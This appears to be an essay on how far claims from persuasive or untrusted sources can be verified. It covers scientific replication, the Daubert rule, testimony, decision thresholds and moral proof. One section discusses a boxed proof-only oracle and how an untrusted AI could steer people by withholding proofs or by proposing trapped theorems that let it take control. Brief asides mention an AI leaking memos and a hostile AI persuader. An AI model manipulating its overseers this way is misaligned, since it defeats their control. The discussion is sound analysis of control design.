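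For years, the best account of where the ECDSA curve seeds came from was testimony. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that an NSA employee had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which somebody had initialized from a computer's clock.

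Anyone can check this for the curve P-256 by starting drand48 with 871,696,354, the Unix timestamp for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Each successive block of 20 output bytes is a candidate seed, and the program rejects those that don't produce a valid curve. The 1,842nd candidate is the seed that NIST published. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that his own version of the program produced the seeds of ten published curves from six clock times.

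Luck can't explain the match. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so trying 7,000 candidates for each second would give about 4 × 10¹¹ seeds. There are more than 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so the chance that one of those tried would match a particular seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³⁶.

Concluding that the curves have no backdoor takes a further inference. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, which would have given it about a billion curves to choose from. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness that used 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many, so the discovery rules out their method. It doesn't rule out a weakness that affects one curve in a million and that only the NSA knew about, but cryptographers have studied these curves for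 25 years without finding one. Nobody knows why only ten of the 21 valid seeds that Valsorda's program found appear in published standards.

### How often scientific findings survive repetition

Most scientific demonstrations don't give identical output each time. Researchers therefore distinguish between reproducing a result (repeating the analysis on the same data) and replicating it (testing the same claim on different data).

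*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant result, usually meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Only 36% of the replications did, and the replication effects were on average half as large as the original ones.

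*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much broader project. The researchers drew papers at random from 54 journals and tried to replicate those for which they could find a willing team and enough resources. The teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers, using the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. About 49% of the papers replicated. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect that contradicted the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which means the typical effect explained about 1% of the variation in an outcome instead of about 6%.

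It doesn't follow that half the original claims were false. The replications were large enough to detect effects of the published size almost every time, but many of those sizes were probably exaggerated. With the median replication sample of 545, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the original claim is true. Pooling each pair and correcting for bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases.

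The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. A persuader who could choose the definition after seeing the results could call many of them either successes or failures, so anyone who requires replication before believing a claim needs to set the definition beforehand.

Replication results vary widely in other fields. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, the first large replication project in its field, reports that 28% of studies replicated. In *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, several laboratories ran the same three experiments. Individual laboratories matched the overall finding in 10 of 12 cases, but matched both its significance and its size in only 7.

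An effect that replicates in one place may not appear in another. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* describes tests of 35 hypotheses, mostly from American studies. The replication rate was 56% in the United States, 50% in France, 45% in Switzerland and 41% in India. Someone who advises an Indian ministry based on an American replication is assuming, without having tested it, that the effect also occurs in India.

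### Rerunning the analysis

Reproducing a result should be easier than replicating it, since it needs no new evidence. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reproduced more than 85% of published claims. When they varied the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

Whether an article's results can be reproduced depends on how much of the work the checkers repeat. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarises 67 attempts to reproduce recent articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, often because the authors hadn't shared the raw data or the code that cleaned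 it. A check that begins with the final dataset would miss mistakes in cleaning the data and convenient choices about whom to exclude.

A rerun may fail because the checker made a mistake. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams independently repeated one published analysis. Among the 39 teams that had the original paper and code, 96% of the effects had the same direction as the original, but only 77% of the models gave exactly the same numbers. AI may make it easier to run the check several times, since *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that coding agents can do this work.

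### How false findings pass without a lie

In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn reported that students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to a different song. The data were real and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers had deliberately obtained this absurd result by measuring many things, checking the data repeatedly before deciding when to stop collecting more, and reporting only the analysis that produced it. In their simulations, combining four such practices raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to 61%.

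Publication bias does the same thing across a whole field. If 20 teams each test a useless treatment once, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a significant result. If journals publish only that one, readers see an honest report of a real experiment and none of the failures. Tyner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the claims in the journals they studied were significant, which is hard to explain unless researchers or editors were filtering the results.

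Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and their studies detect 80% of the real effects. Journals publish every significant result and nothing else. Independent teams then replicate each published finding with a fixed plan. Their replications also detect 80% of the real effects, and give a significant result in the original direction for 2.5% of the false findings.

| Chance that a wrong idea gets a significant result | True findings published | False findings published | Share true | Share true among those that replicate |
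|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% | 98% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 93% |
| 61% | 80 | 549 | 13% | 82% |

One independent replication repairs most of the damage, even in the bottom row, because the second team can't adjust its analysis to fit the data. If the original team repeated the study with the same freedoms, 61% of the false findings in that row would be significant again, and at least half of those would point in the same direction as before.

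Preregistration removes some of this freedom by having researchers publish their plan before they see the data. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in 2021 that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of psychology papers that journals had accepted based on such a plan, and in 96% of ordinary ones. The gap is too large to dismiss, although some of it could arise because researchers use the stricter format for riskier ideas.

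Someone still has to compare the preregistered plan with the published paper. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* reports that 42 of 50 preregistered articles departed from their plans, and that 17 of those 42 disclosed none of the changes. A persuader could also register twenty plans and mention only one, or invent the data.

An explanation can be wrong even if the study supporting it was preregistered and replicated. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share the same faulty measure or overlook the same hidden cause. Any number of strangers could have repeated the first demonstrations with the horse Clever Hans and still been wrong about how he produced his answers. Pfungst made progress by finding a condition in which the rival explanations predicted different results. If Hans could do arithmetic, he should have answered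 just as well when the questioner didn't know the answer.

### A comparable rule in American courts

US federal judges have applied a rule of this kind to expert witnesses since 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families argued that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which found that the drug caused birth defects. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts had excluded this testimony because other scientists did not generally accept the experts' methods.

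The Supreme Court replaced general acceptance with a broader standard. Before jurors hear an expert, the judge considers whether anyone can test the expert's method and has done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Judges can weigh these factors as they see fit. When the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court, the court excluded the families' experts again. Since December 2023, the federal rule has explicitly required whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the standard.

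The Daubert standard restricts what jurors hear, so they don't have to resist a persuasive expert. But it relies on judges to check the science, and most judges have little scientific training. In a 2001 survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, most supported this role, but only about 5% clearly understood what it means for a claim to be testable, and 4% understood error rates. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a description of a harassment case in which an expert relied on a psychological study. For some judges the study was sound, and for others it had a basic flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor peer review reliably affected whether the judges would admit the testimony.

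The standard also seems to keep out some kinds of experts more than others. D. Michael Risinger reviewed federal decisions in 2000 and found that companies and other civil defendants usually won when they challenged the reliability of a plaintiff's expert, while criminal defendants who challenged the government's experts almost always lost. Win rates alone can't show that judges were wrong, because the challenged evidence may have differed in quality. But in 2016 a panel of President Obama's scientific advisers concluded that matching bite marks to a suspect's teeth, which courts had admitted as evidence for decades, fell far short of scientific standards.

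Daubert can also exclude true claims that nobody has studied yet. The first people harmed by a new chemical may be right about the cause, but they will have no published studies or known error rate to cite. If the court excludes their expert, the jury cannot weigh whatever evidence there is.

It is unclear how much the wording of the standard matters. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon compared states that used Daubert with states that kept the older test of general acceptance. If Daubert were stricter, defendants in states with the older test should have been more likely to move their cases to federal court, where Daubert applies. Cheng and Yoon found no evidence that they were.

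### Claims that nobody can repeat

A claim about a single historical event can meet this condition if the event left something behind that people can still test. For example, anyone can check which clock time produces the P-256 seed, even though nobody can rerun August 1997. Most private conversations leave nothing to test. The politician whose AI accused an adviser of disloyalty could still test whether the adviser is leaking now, by giving each member of staff a differently worded memo and seeing which version reaches the press. If the adviser's version leaked three times in a row, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The adviser might still be innocent, since an AI with access to the memos could have leaked them itself.

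Studies of slow effects are hard to repeat because the world changes in the meantime. Finding out whether a childhood diet affects health at 70 takes most of a lifetime, and by then children eat different food and doctors treat old age differently. Even a few years can be long enough to cause this problem. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone replicating a 2009 American study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on whether the original effect was about Obama or about presidents, which may be unclear from the original study.

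Some experiments are too dangerous to run. Researchers can't give people a suspected poison to see whether it kills them, so they study animals, accidents and people who were exposed by chance, and then argue that the results apply more widely. Nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years, but scientists accept that smoking causes lung cancer because many kinds of study, each with different weaknesses, support the same conclusion. Tobacco companies spent decades replying that the link was only statistical and that nobody had proved the cause. Smokers who accepted only controlled experiments on people would have had no reason to change their beliefs about the risk.

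## How much practical belief could pass

Most practical decisions have a deadline, and a check that finishes after it doesn't help. The table lists ten beliefs that a patient, a voter and a government minister might need, with the best check available for each. The times given are approximate.

| Who | Belief | Best check | When the result arrives | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
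| Patient | My irregular heartbeat is harmless | A second cardiologist reads the same trace without knowing the first opinion | Within days | Whether both cardiologists are competent |
| Patient | This drug prevents strokes | Repeated clinical trials | Now if someone has run them, otherwise in about ten years | Whether I will respond like the people in the trials |
| Patient | My surgeon is good at this operation | The surgeon's past results | Now, if the hospital publishes them | Whether the surgeon took easier cases |
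| Patient | My friend means it when she offers to look after my children | Her record of keeping promises | Now for the record, after the operation for this promise | Whether she is being honest this time |
| Voter | The counting software adds up the votes correctly | Formal proof | Before the election, if someone writes one | Whether the machines run that software and the ballots are genuine |
| Voter | Unemployment fell last year | Rerunning the official analysis | Within weeks | Whether the interviewers recorded honest answers |
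| Voter | This candidate will cut taxes | A forecaster with a good record | Before the vote for the forecast, years later for the outcome | Whether the record covers questions like this |
| Minister | The neighbouring state intends to invade | A forecaster with a good record | Now for the forecast, perhaps never for the intention | What its leaders want |
| Minister | A lower speed limit will reduce deaths | A trial on randomly chosen roads | In two or three years | Whether the effect will last and extend to other roads |
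| Minister | The flood barrier will survive a severe storm | An engineering proof and tests of the materials | Before construction | Whether storms will be worse than the engineers assumed |

Formal proof applies directly to the counting software and partly to the flood barrier. People must decide about the friend, the candidate and the neighbouring state before they can see the outcome. The minister could wait for the speed-limit trial, but if the lower limit works, people it would have saved will die on the other roads in the meantime.

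The neighbouring state's intentions are especially hard to check. An invasion would confirm the minister's fear, but too late to prepare. If no invasion comes, the state's leaders may never have planned one, or the minister's preparations may have deterred them. The leaders may also not have decided yet, in which case there is no settled intention to discover.

People are also poor at judging honesty directly. *Effective filtering*, by the philosopher J. P. Grodniewicz, reviews experiments in which listeners told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In studies of couples, friends and families, people were right at most 65% of the time. Many of these studies found that people did worse with those close to them than with strangers, though they felt surer of their judgement.

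Suppose the patient's friend tells the truth 95% of the time, and the patient correctly identifies 65% of truths and 65% of lies. If the friend seems to be lying, the odds that she is telling the truth fall from 19 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which is still a 91% chance. The patient learns much more from having known her for years than from watching her face.

### Why so much depends on other people's word

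In most rows of the table, the patient, voter or minister has to trust somebody else's honesty or competence even after the check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that such trust is unavoidable. He lists beliefs for which he doesn't have the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

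Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim by having good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it, even if the layperson could never do or understand the expert's research. Having struggled with first-year calculus, he doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He says that someone who tried to check everything would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Patients can ask other doctors about a cardiologist, but then they are relying on those doctors too.

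Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose results appeared in a paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. A physicist working alone would need 160 years for this work. One of the physicists expected another team to get considerably better results within three years. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

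If a verification gate required every listener to do the check personally, almost nothing in the table would pass. If it accepted checks by other people, the listener would have to trust those people to have done them. That can still be better than trusting an expert's private judgement, because a false report of a public check is easier to expose. For example, anyone with the data can rerun the unemployment figures.

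Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that public decision-makers inevitably depend on experts, and that demanding that individuals master every complex field is no solution. He also warns that deferring to experts cuts off debate.

Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer when they suspect that an expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument. A listener who knows that skilled persuaders are around has grounds for such suspicion from the start. By Hardwig's argument, a patient therefore has good reason to believe a cardiologist, but little reason to believe an anonymous message that sounds as if a cardiologist wrote it.

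### Do listeners need independent grounds for trust?

Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs before believing a speaker, but not about how much people rely on testimony. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most on both sides accept that testimony may be the only way to gain knowledge as broad as people usually think they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* states the two main positions as rules.

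Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, say that listeners need positive reasons, not based on testimony, to think a speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say that listeners may believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. Reid thought that whatever justifies people in trusting their senses also justifies them in trusting speakers. On this view, people naturally tend to tell the truth, believe others and have some sense of when to doubt them.

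The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects to the version of reductionism that requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. If I confirm Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I am still relying on testimony. To avoid this, I would have to check more facts about history, medicine and biology for myself than anyone has time to check.

Under Elizabeth Fricker's version, a listener need only check whether this speaker is reliable on this subject and this occasion. For example, someone whose friend often announces a new puppy can visit and look. Critics reply that this is still too demanding, because a traveller can reasonably believe a stranger's directions without such a check, and a three-year-old can reasonably believe a parent. Fricker exempts young children. Reductionists object that Reid's rule would let people believe a random blogger merely because they had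 no particular reason for doubt.

A verification gate resembles reductionism but is much stricter, because a reductionist can count years of friendship as grounds for trust. On Fricker's view, a reliable speaker needs no certificate for each claim. Coady's objection also applies to track records, because a minister who compares a forecaster's predictions with the outcomes will usually have learned the outcomes from officials or newspapers.

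If Reid and Coady are right, the strict gate is a mistake as a general rule, because it forbids beliefs that people are entitled to hold. But they could still accept a gate for a source known to manipulate people, since its manipulation is a reason to doubt it. Both sides can therefore let the patient believe a trusted doctor and the politician demand a check from a suspect AI. They disagree most about messages from unknown sources, which a persuader can send in large numbers.

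Fricker expects listeners to watch for signs of dishonesty, which she thinks liars very often show in their manner. Lie-detection experiments count against this, but she replies that laboratories differ from everyday life, where people mostly deal with family and friends, and that listeners might learn to do better. Grodniewicz thinks hardly any experiment could meet her standard. He thinks suspicion works over the long run instead, because listeners catch some lies. That makes lying risky, so most of what people hear is true. This deterrent gives little protection against a persuader that loses nothing when caught, such as an AI that can come back under a new name.

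People may also be unable to follow the strict rule, since it requires them to understand a claim without starting to believe it. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people under time pressure came to believe statements that the experimenters had labelled false. Later research, which Grodniewicz also reviews, suggests that people automatically reject statements that clash with what they know, such as "Soft soap is edible", but accept many others before considering the source. A voter who hears an invented detail about an unfamiliar bill may believe it before remembering to ask for a certificate.

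### A machine that can only submit proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky has described what may be the strictest check, the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance, and an untrusted AI tries to prove it. A proof checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, and nobody sees the proof. In one version, the experimenters then destroy the equipment with thermite.

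Yudkowsky arrives at this design through an imaginary dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob objects to each version. When she suggests asking it which of two policies is better, he replies that even this answer could steer people towards disaster. When she restricts it to proofs of chosen theorems, he agrees that the system might work but says it is now useless.

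The policy adviser and the prover each send one bit. The adviser can choose either answer, but the prover can produce a 1 only if the theorem follows from the axioms, assuming the checker works.

The prover can still influence people by withholding proofs. If it can prove 20 of the theorems on a fixed list, it can produce any of 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to submit. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay that otherwise defends this kind of machine, calls the problem potentially fatal, because the AI could guide people towards a dangerous plan by refusing to help with the alternatives. The essay suggests deciding in advance which question will follow each answer. This would stop people from improvising when a proof is missing, but they would need to know almost the whole plan before they began.

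Bob complains that the machine's usefulness is limited because the hard work lies in choosing the theorem. He works on the theory of safe AI, where researchers hardly ever know which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true. He guesses that the machine would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own field only a week or a month. Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. Bob objects that its suggestions could contain a hidden trap, such as a design for a new AI that has a proved property but also lets the old AI take control. The AI would again be choosing what people read, and as with any selected truth, they could not tell from a valid proof why it had chosen that theorem.

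### Replies from people who would use the machine

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem could save the world, building an AI to find it would "immediately trump everything else". But he doubts that anyone can write down such a theorem. One of his examples of a task that is hard to formalize is having an AI put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. He thinks that anyone who could state this as a theorem would already have done more than all the work needed to make an AI safe. *Provably safe systems* (2023) is more hopeful, and expects that AI will make it increasingly routine to design systems with proofs of safety.

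A commenter on *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* objected that a 1 from the machine would merely show that a problem has a solution. The author replied that people could recover the solution by asking a series of questions. Suppose they want a design that meets a mathematical specification, and the first such design in dictionary order is the three-bit string 011. The questions would be:

- Does any valid design start with 0? (Yes.)
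- Does any start with 00? (No, so the design starts with 01.)
- Is 010 valid? (No, so the design is 011.)

A design of a million bits would take about a million questions. The AI must also prove the "no" answers, and the proposal uses interactive proofs for this. Because only one answer is correct, the AI can't choose between a harmless design and a harmful one. But it can still refuse to answer, and a careless specification can have a harmful first solution.

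The most plausible uses in the essay are writing software to a specification, finding security flaws and breaking codes. The author thinks these would bring money and power but probably not protect the world from dangerous AI. Molecular machines might, but it is unclear whether anyone could specify them mathematically. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using the machine to make a fortune and then funding an agency to monitor dangerous AI research. A commenter pointed out that these are two separate plans, and that many clever people already look for ways to make money with AI.

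*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 uses, including better encryption, faster chips, a provably honest chatbot and settling whether God exists. Commenters objected that nobody can state most of these as theorems, and the author estimated that only two or three would be practical with near-future systems. The list also relies on the machine to turn informal questions into formal ones. That would let the AI decide what the questions mean, although the oracle was designed to remove that kind of freedom.

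### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Bob was right that such a machine could advance mathematics a great deal. The Washington Post (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. *The month AI conquered math* describes a run of similar results in July. A public OpenAI model proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour, and an Anthropic model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

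In all these cases, people had stated the conjecture decades earlier. The mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post that scientists also have to find interesting questions. She said a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth and probably learn nothing worth knowing. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes one of his best theorems. As soon as he thought of it, he knew that it was true and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part was finding definitions that made it easy to express.

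AI can now do some of this work too. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says that he guided Claude to a promising setting and that Claude then supplied dozens of surprising ideas. But they had worked together for months, with Claude free to suggest whatever it liked. A provability oracle would have given him one bit, and mathematicians would have learned that the hypothesis is true but not why.

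Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If so, developing provers may be unsafe even if restricting them to one bit keeps their answers safe. A perfect prover would help the patient, voter and minister mainly with the counting software and the flood barrier.

### When waiting does more harm than being deceived

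People often have to choose between acting on an unchecked claim and waiting for a check. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, L the harm from acting on it if it is false, and D the harm from waiting if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − p)L from acting now and pD from waiting. Waiting is therefore worse when

p > L / (L + D).

The table applies this to five claims. The harms are in arbitrary units, and all the numbers except the thresholds are invented for illustration.

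| Claim | L | D | Act if p is above | p after hearing the claim | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor says I may have meningitis and need antibiotics now | 1 | 100 | 1% | 30% | Act |
| Officials say the river will flood my street tonight | 5 | 100 | 5% | 40% | Act |
| An AI says my adviser is disloyal, so I should dismiss them | 10 | 5 | 67% | 20% | Wait |
| A caller says my savings are at risk and I must move them | 100 | 10 | 91% | 2% | Wait |
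| A report says a neighbour will attack, so we should strike first | 1,000 | 200 | 83% | 60% | Wait |

The patient should take the antibiotics even though the doctor is probably wrong about meningitis, but the minister should not strike first, even though the report is probably right, because starting a war by mistake would be so harmful.

The strict rule can give the wrong answer in the first case because it doesn't let the doctor's word change p. Suppose the patient thought meningitis was 0.1% likely before the appointment. Under the strict rule, p stays at 0.1%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the patient refuses the antibiotics until a laboratory confirms the diagnosis, which may be too late.

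Persuaders can exploit this reasoning by inventing a deadline. A caller who wants someone to move their savings will say there is no time to check. The urgency is part of the claim, so it needs its own evidence, which is sometimes quick to get. The person called can hang up, for example, and ring the bank on its published number.

Waiting also has a downside when no decision is urgent, because people who reject new claims keep their old mistakes. For example, a patient who wrongly believes that a medicine is safe will keep taking it while waiting for someone to certify a warning about it.

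Suppose a person has 1,000 beliefs, of which 100 are wrong. Other people offer true corrections for 80 of the errors, along with 20 false corrections that would each replace a true belief with a false one. Someone who accepts every correction ends up with 40 errors. If only a tenth of the true corrections can pass a check, and none of the false ones do, someone who accepts only corrections that pass ends up with 92. This strict rule leaves fewer errors only if there are more than 72 false corrections, almost as many as the true ones. A patient talking to ordinary doctors is unlikely to hear that many falsehoods, but someone who gets all their news from a hostile AI could easily hear more.

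## How much moral belief could pass

Moral beliefs seem to do even worse under the strict rule than practical ones. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

- The rule lets a mind change its belief in a claim only when a proof, a forecasting record or a repeatable demonstration supports the change.
- None of these can support a change in a basic moral belief.
- A mind that follows the rule therefore never acquires a new basic moral belief or gives up an old one.

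A basic moral belief is one that doesn't rest on any other moral belief. "Factory farming is wrong" usually isn't basic, because people infer it from facts about farms and another moral belief, such as that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a small benefit. The first premise restates the rule, so the argument depends on whether the second is true.

### Getting an "ought" from an "is"

David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The thesis that no such step is logically valid became known as Hume's law. If it is true, nobody can prove a moral claim from facts alone.

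In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found what looked like a counterexample. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, presents it as a pair of arguments, which go roughly like this:

- Tea is popular in England. So either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander should be shot.
- Tea is not popular in England. But either tea is popular there or every New Zealander should be shot. So every New Zealander should be shot.

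Both arguments are valid, and one of them derives a moral conclusion from factual premises. If the either-or sentence is a moral claim, the argument that ends with it does this; otherwise, the argument that uses it as a premise does.

A persuader couldn't use this trick to get a moral belief past a proof checker, because its two arguments rely on contradictory claims about tea. But suppose a careless mind accepts the either-or sentence because tea is popular, stores it as proved, and later learns that the tea statistics were wrong. If it keeps the stored sentence, it has to conclude that every New Zealander should be shot. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore remember what each certified belief depends on.

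In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell proves a version of the law that survives Prior's examples. In the standard logic of obligation, people ought to do something if they do it in every ideal world. A claim counts as normative if changing which worlds are ideal can turn it from true to false, and premises count as descriptive if no such change affects whether they are true. If an argument has true descriptive premises and a normative conclusion that such a change would make false, the argument isn't valid, because the premises would still be true after the change.

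Russell's law makes an exception for conclusions that no such change could make false as long as the premises are true. Prior's either-or sentence is one, because the popularity of tea makes it true whatever the ideal worlds are like. A more useful exception comes from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a lifeguard can't reach both of two drowning swimmers, it follows that she has no duty to save both. Facts can therefore cancel a duty, if people treat the principle as part of logic and not as a moral premise. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, points out the odder case that whatever is necessary also counts as obligatory.

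Russell's theorem also shows that nobody can deduce a general law from particular cases, or the future from the past. Pigden argues that Hume's law therefore gives non-cognitivists, who think that moral sentences don't state facts, no reason to conclude that moral claims are neither true nor false. Claims about the future don't follow from the past, yet nobody concludes from this that they are neither true nor false.

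Scientists believe general laws they haven't deduced, because experiments support those laws. The barrier would therefore matter less if something like experiments could support moral claims. *In defense of the gap* suggests that the barrier leaves moral realists, who believe in moral facts, to argue for whatever best explains the philosophical data.

### What an impossibility theorem can change

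Proof can also show that moral beliefs conflict with one another, as in the philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which compares three imaginary populations.

| Population | People and their welfare | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| A+ | The same 100 at 100, and 100 more at 40 | 70 | 14,000 |
| B | 200 people at 75 | 75 | 15,000 |

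Four claims about them all seem plausible:

- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living.
- B is better than A+, because its average and total are higher and everyone is equal.
- If one population is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

The last three claims imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the first. Giving up the first claim removes the contradiction, but we can then repeat the same reasoning starting from B. Each round doubles the number of people and cuts their welfare by a quarter. After 16 rounds, the supposedly better population has about 6.6 million people, each with a welfare of 1 and a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

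Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded the paradox in the proof assistant Isabelle. One automatic tool found the contradiction, and another found a consistent example once they dropped the ordering rule in the last claim. They also found that a weaker rule, which forbids only circles of strict betterness, avoids the contradiction. Under it, A can be better than B, B better than A+, and A+ exactly as good as A, since the circle contains a tie. On one common definition of "best", the contradiction arose only when they also assumed a finite number of possible worlds. They leave to philosophers the question of whether these results make the repugnant conclusion more attractive.

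Other theorems rule out some ways of escaping the problem. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) replaces the demand to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker one, and Arrhenius's *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* proves such theorems without the ordering rule. According to *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), another of his theorems shows that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One is the sadistic conclusion, which *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) describes as the view that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. These theorems have premises too, and critics have questioned the assumption that a finite series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare.

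A theorem like this can change basic moral beliefs, so the second premise of the argument is false as it stands. The table shows two people who had treated the four claims about A, A+ and B as independent, and who then learn that the claims can't all be true.

| Claim | Ada before | Ada after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 80% | 30% | 95% | 82% |
| A+ is at least as good as A | 95% | 82% | 80% | 30% |
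| B is better than A+ | 95% | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| The ordering rule | 99% | 96% | 99% | 96% |

Ada and Ben learned the same theorem and both updated correctly, but Ada now leans towards the repugnant conclusion and Ben towards the view that adding good lives can make the world worse. The theorem most lowers a person's confidence in the claim they already doubted most, so a persuader who knew Ada's doubts could choose a theorem to suit those doubts.

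### Calibrating a moral expert

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that people can't check a moral expert's record as they would check a forecaster's. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, she compares moral experts with weather apps and shoemakers. Someone who knows no meteorology or shoemaking can still see whether it rains or whether the shoes last. But to decide whether the utilitarian Peter Singer or the Kantian Christine Korsgaard is the better judge of right and wrong, people have to use their own moral judgement. Her interviewers point out that someone with no sense of direction can still find a good guide, but someone with bad moral judgement will probably choose a bad moral expert.

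Qualifications don't settle who is a moral expert. Singer has suggested that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts and theories, know the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that professors who easily meet these conditions contradict one another. Cholbi argues that the conditions for moral expertise themselves depend on moral theory.

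McGrath regards this as a practical difficulty, which would shrink if moral theorists ever came to agree. She also thinks that people already have some weak evidence. Unrest may be a sign that a society is unjust. If I have often disagreed with you and usually come round to your view after further thought, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree.

A persuader would do very well on that last test, since persuaders are good at changing people's minds. The test is informative only if something other than the persuader changed my mind, such as years of experience.

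McGrath's interviewers suggested looking at history instead. Jeremy Bentham was early to take animals' suffering seriously, and John Stuart Mill was early to defend women's rights. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath agreed that being ahead on such issues would count in favour of their view, though one would need to compare their record with that of Kantians and others. But this record is judged by today's moral beliefs, and Bentham's contemporaries would have thought many of his views wrong. It is also easy to forget the causes that lost, such as eugenics, which many social reformers of the early twentieth century supported while being ahead of their time on some other issues.

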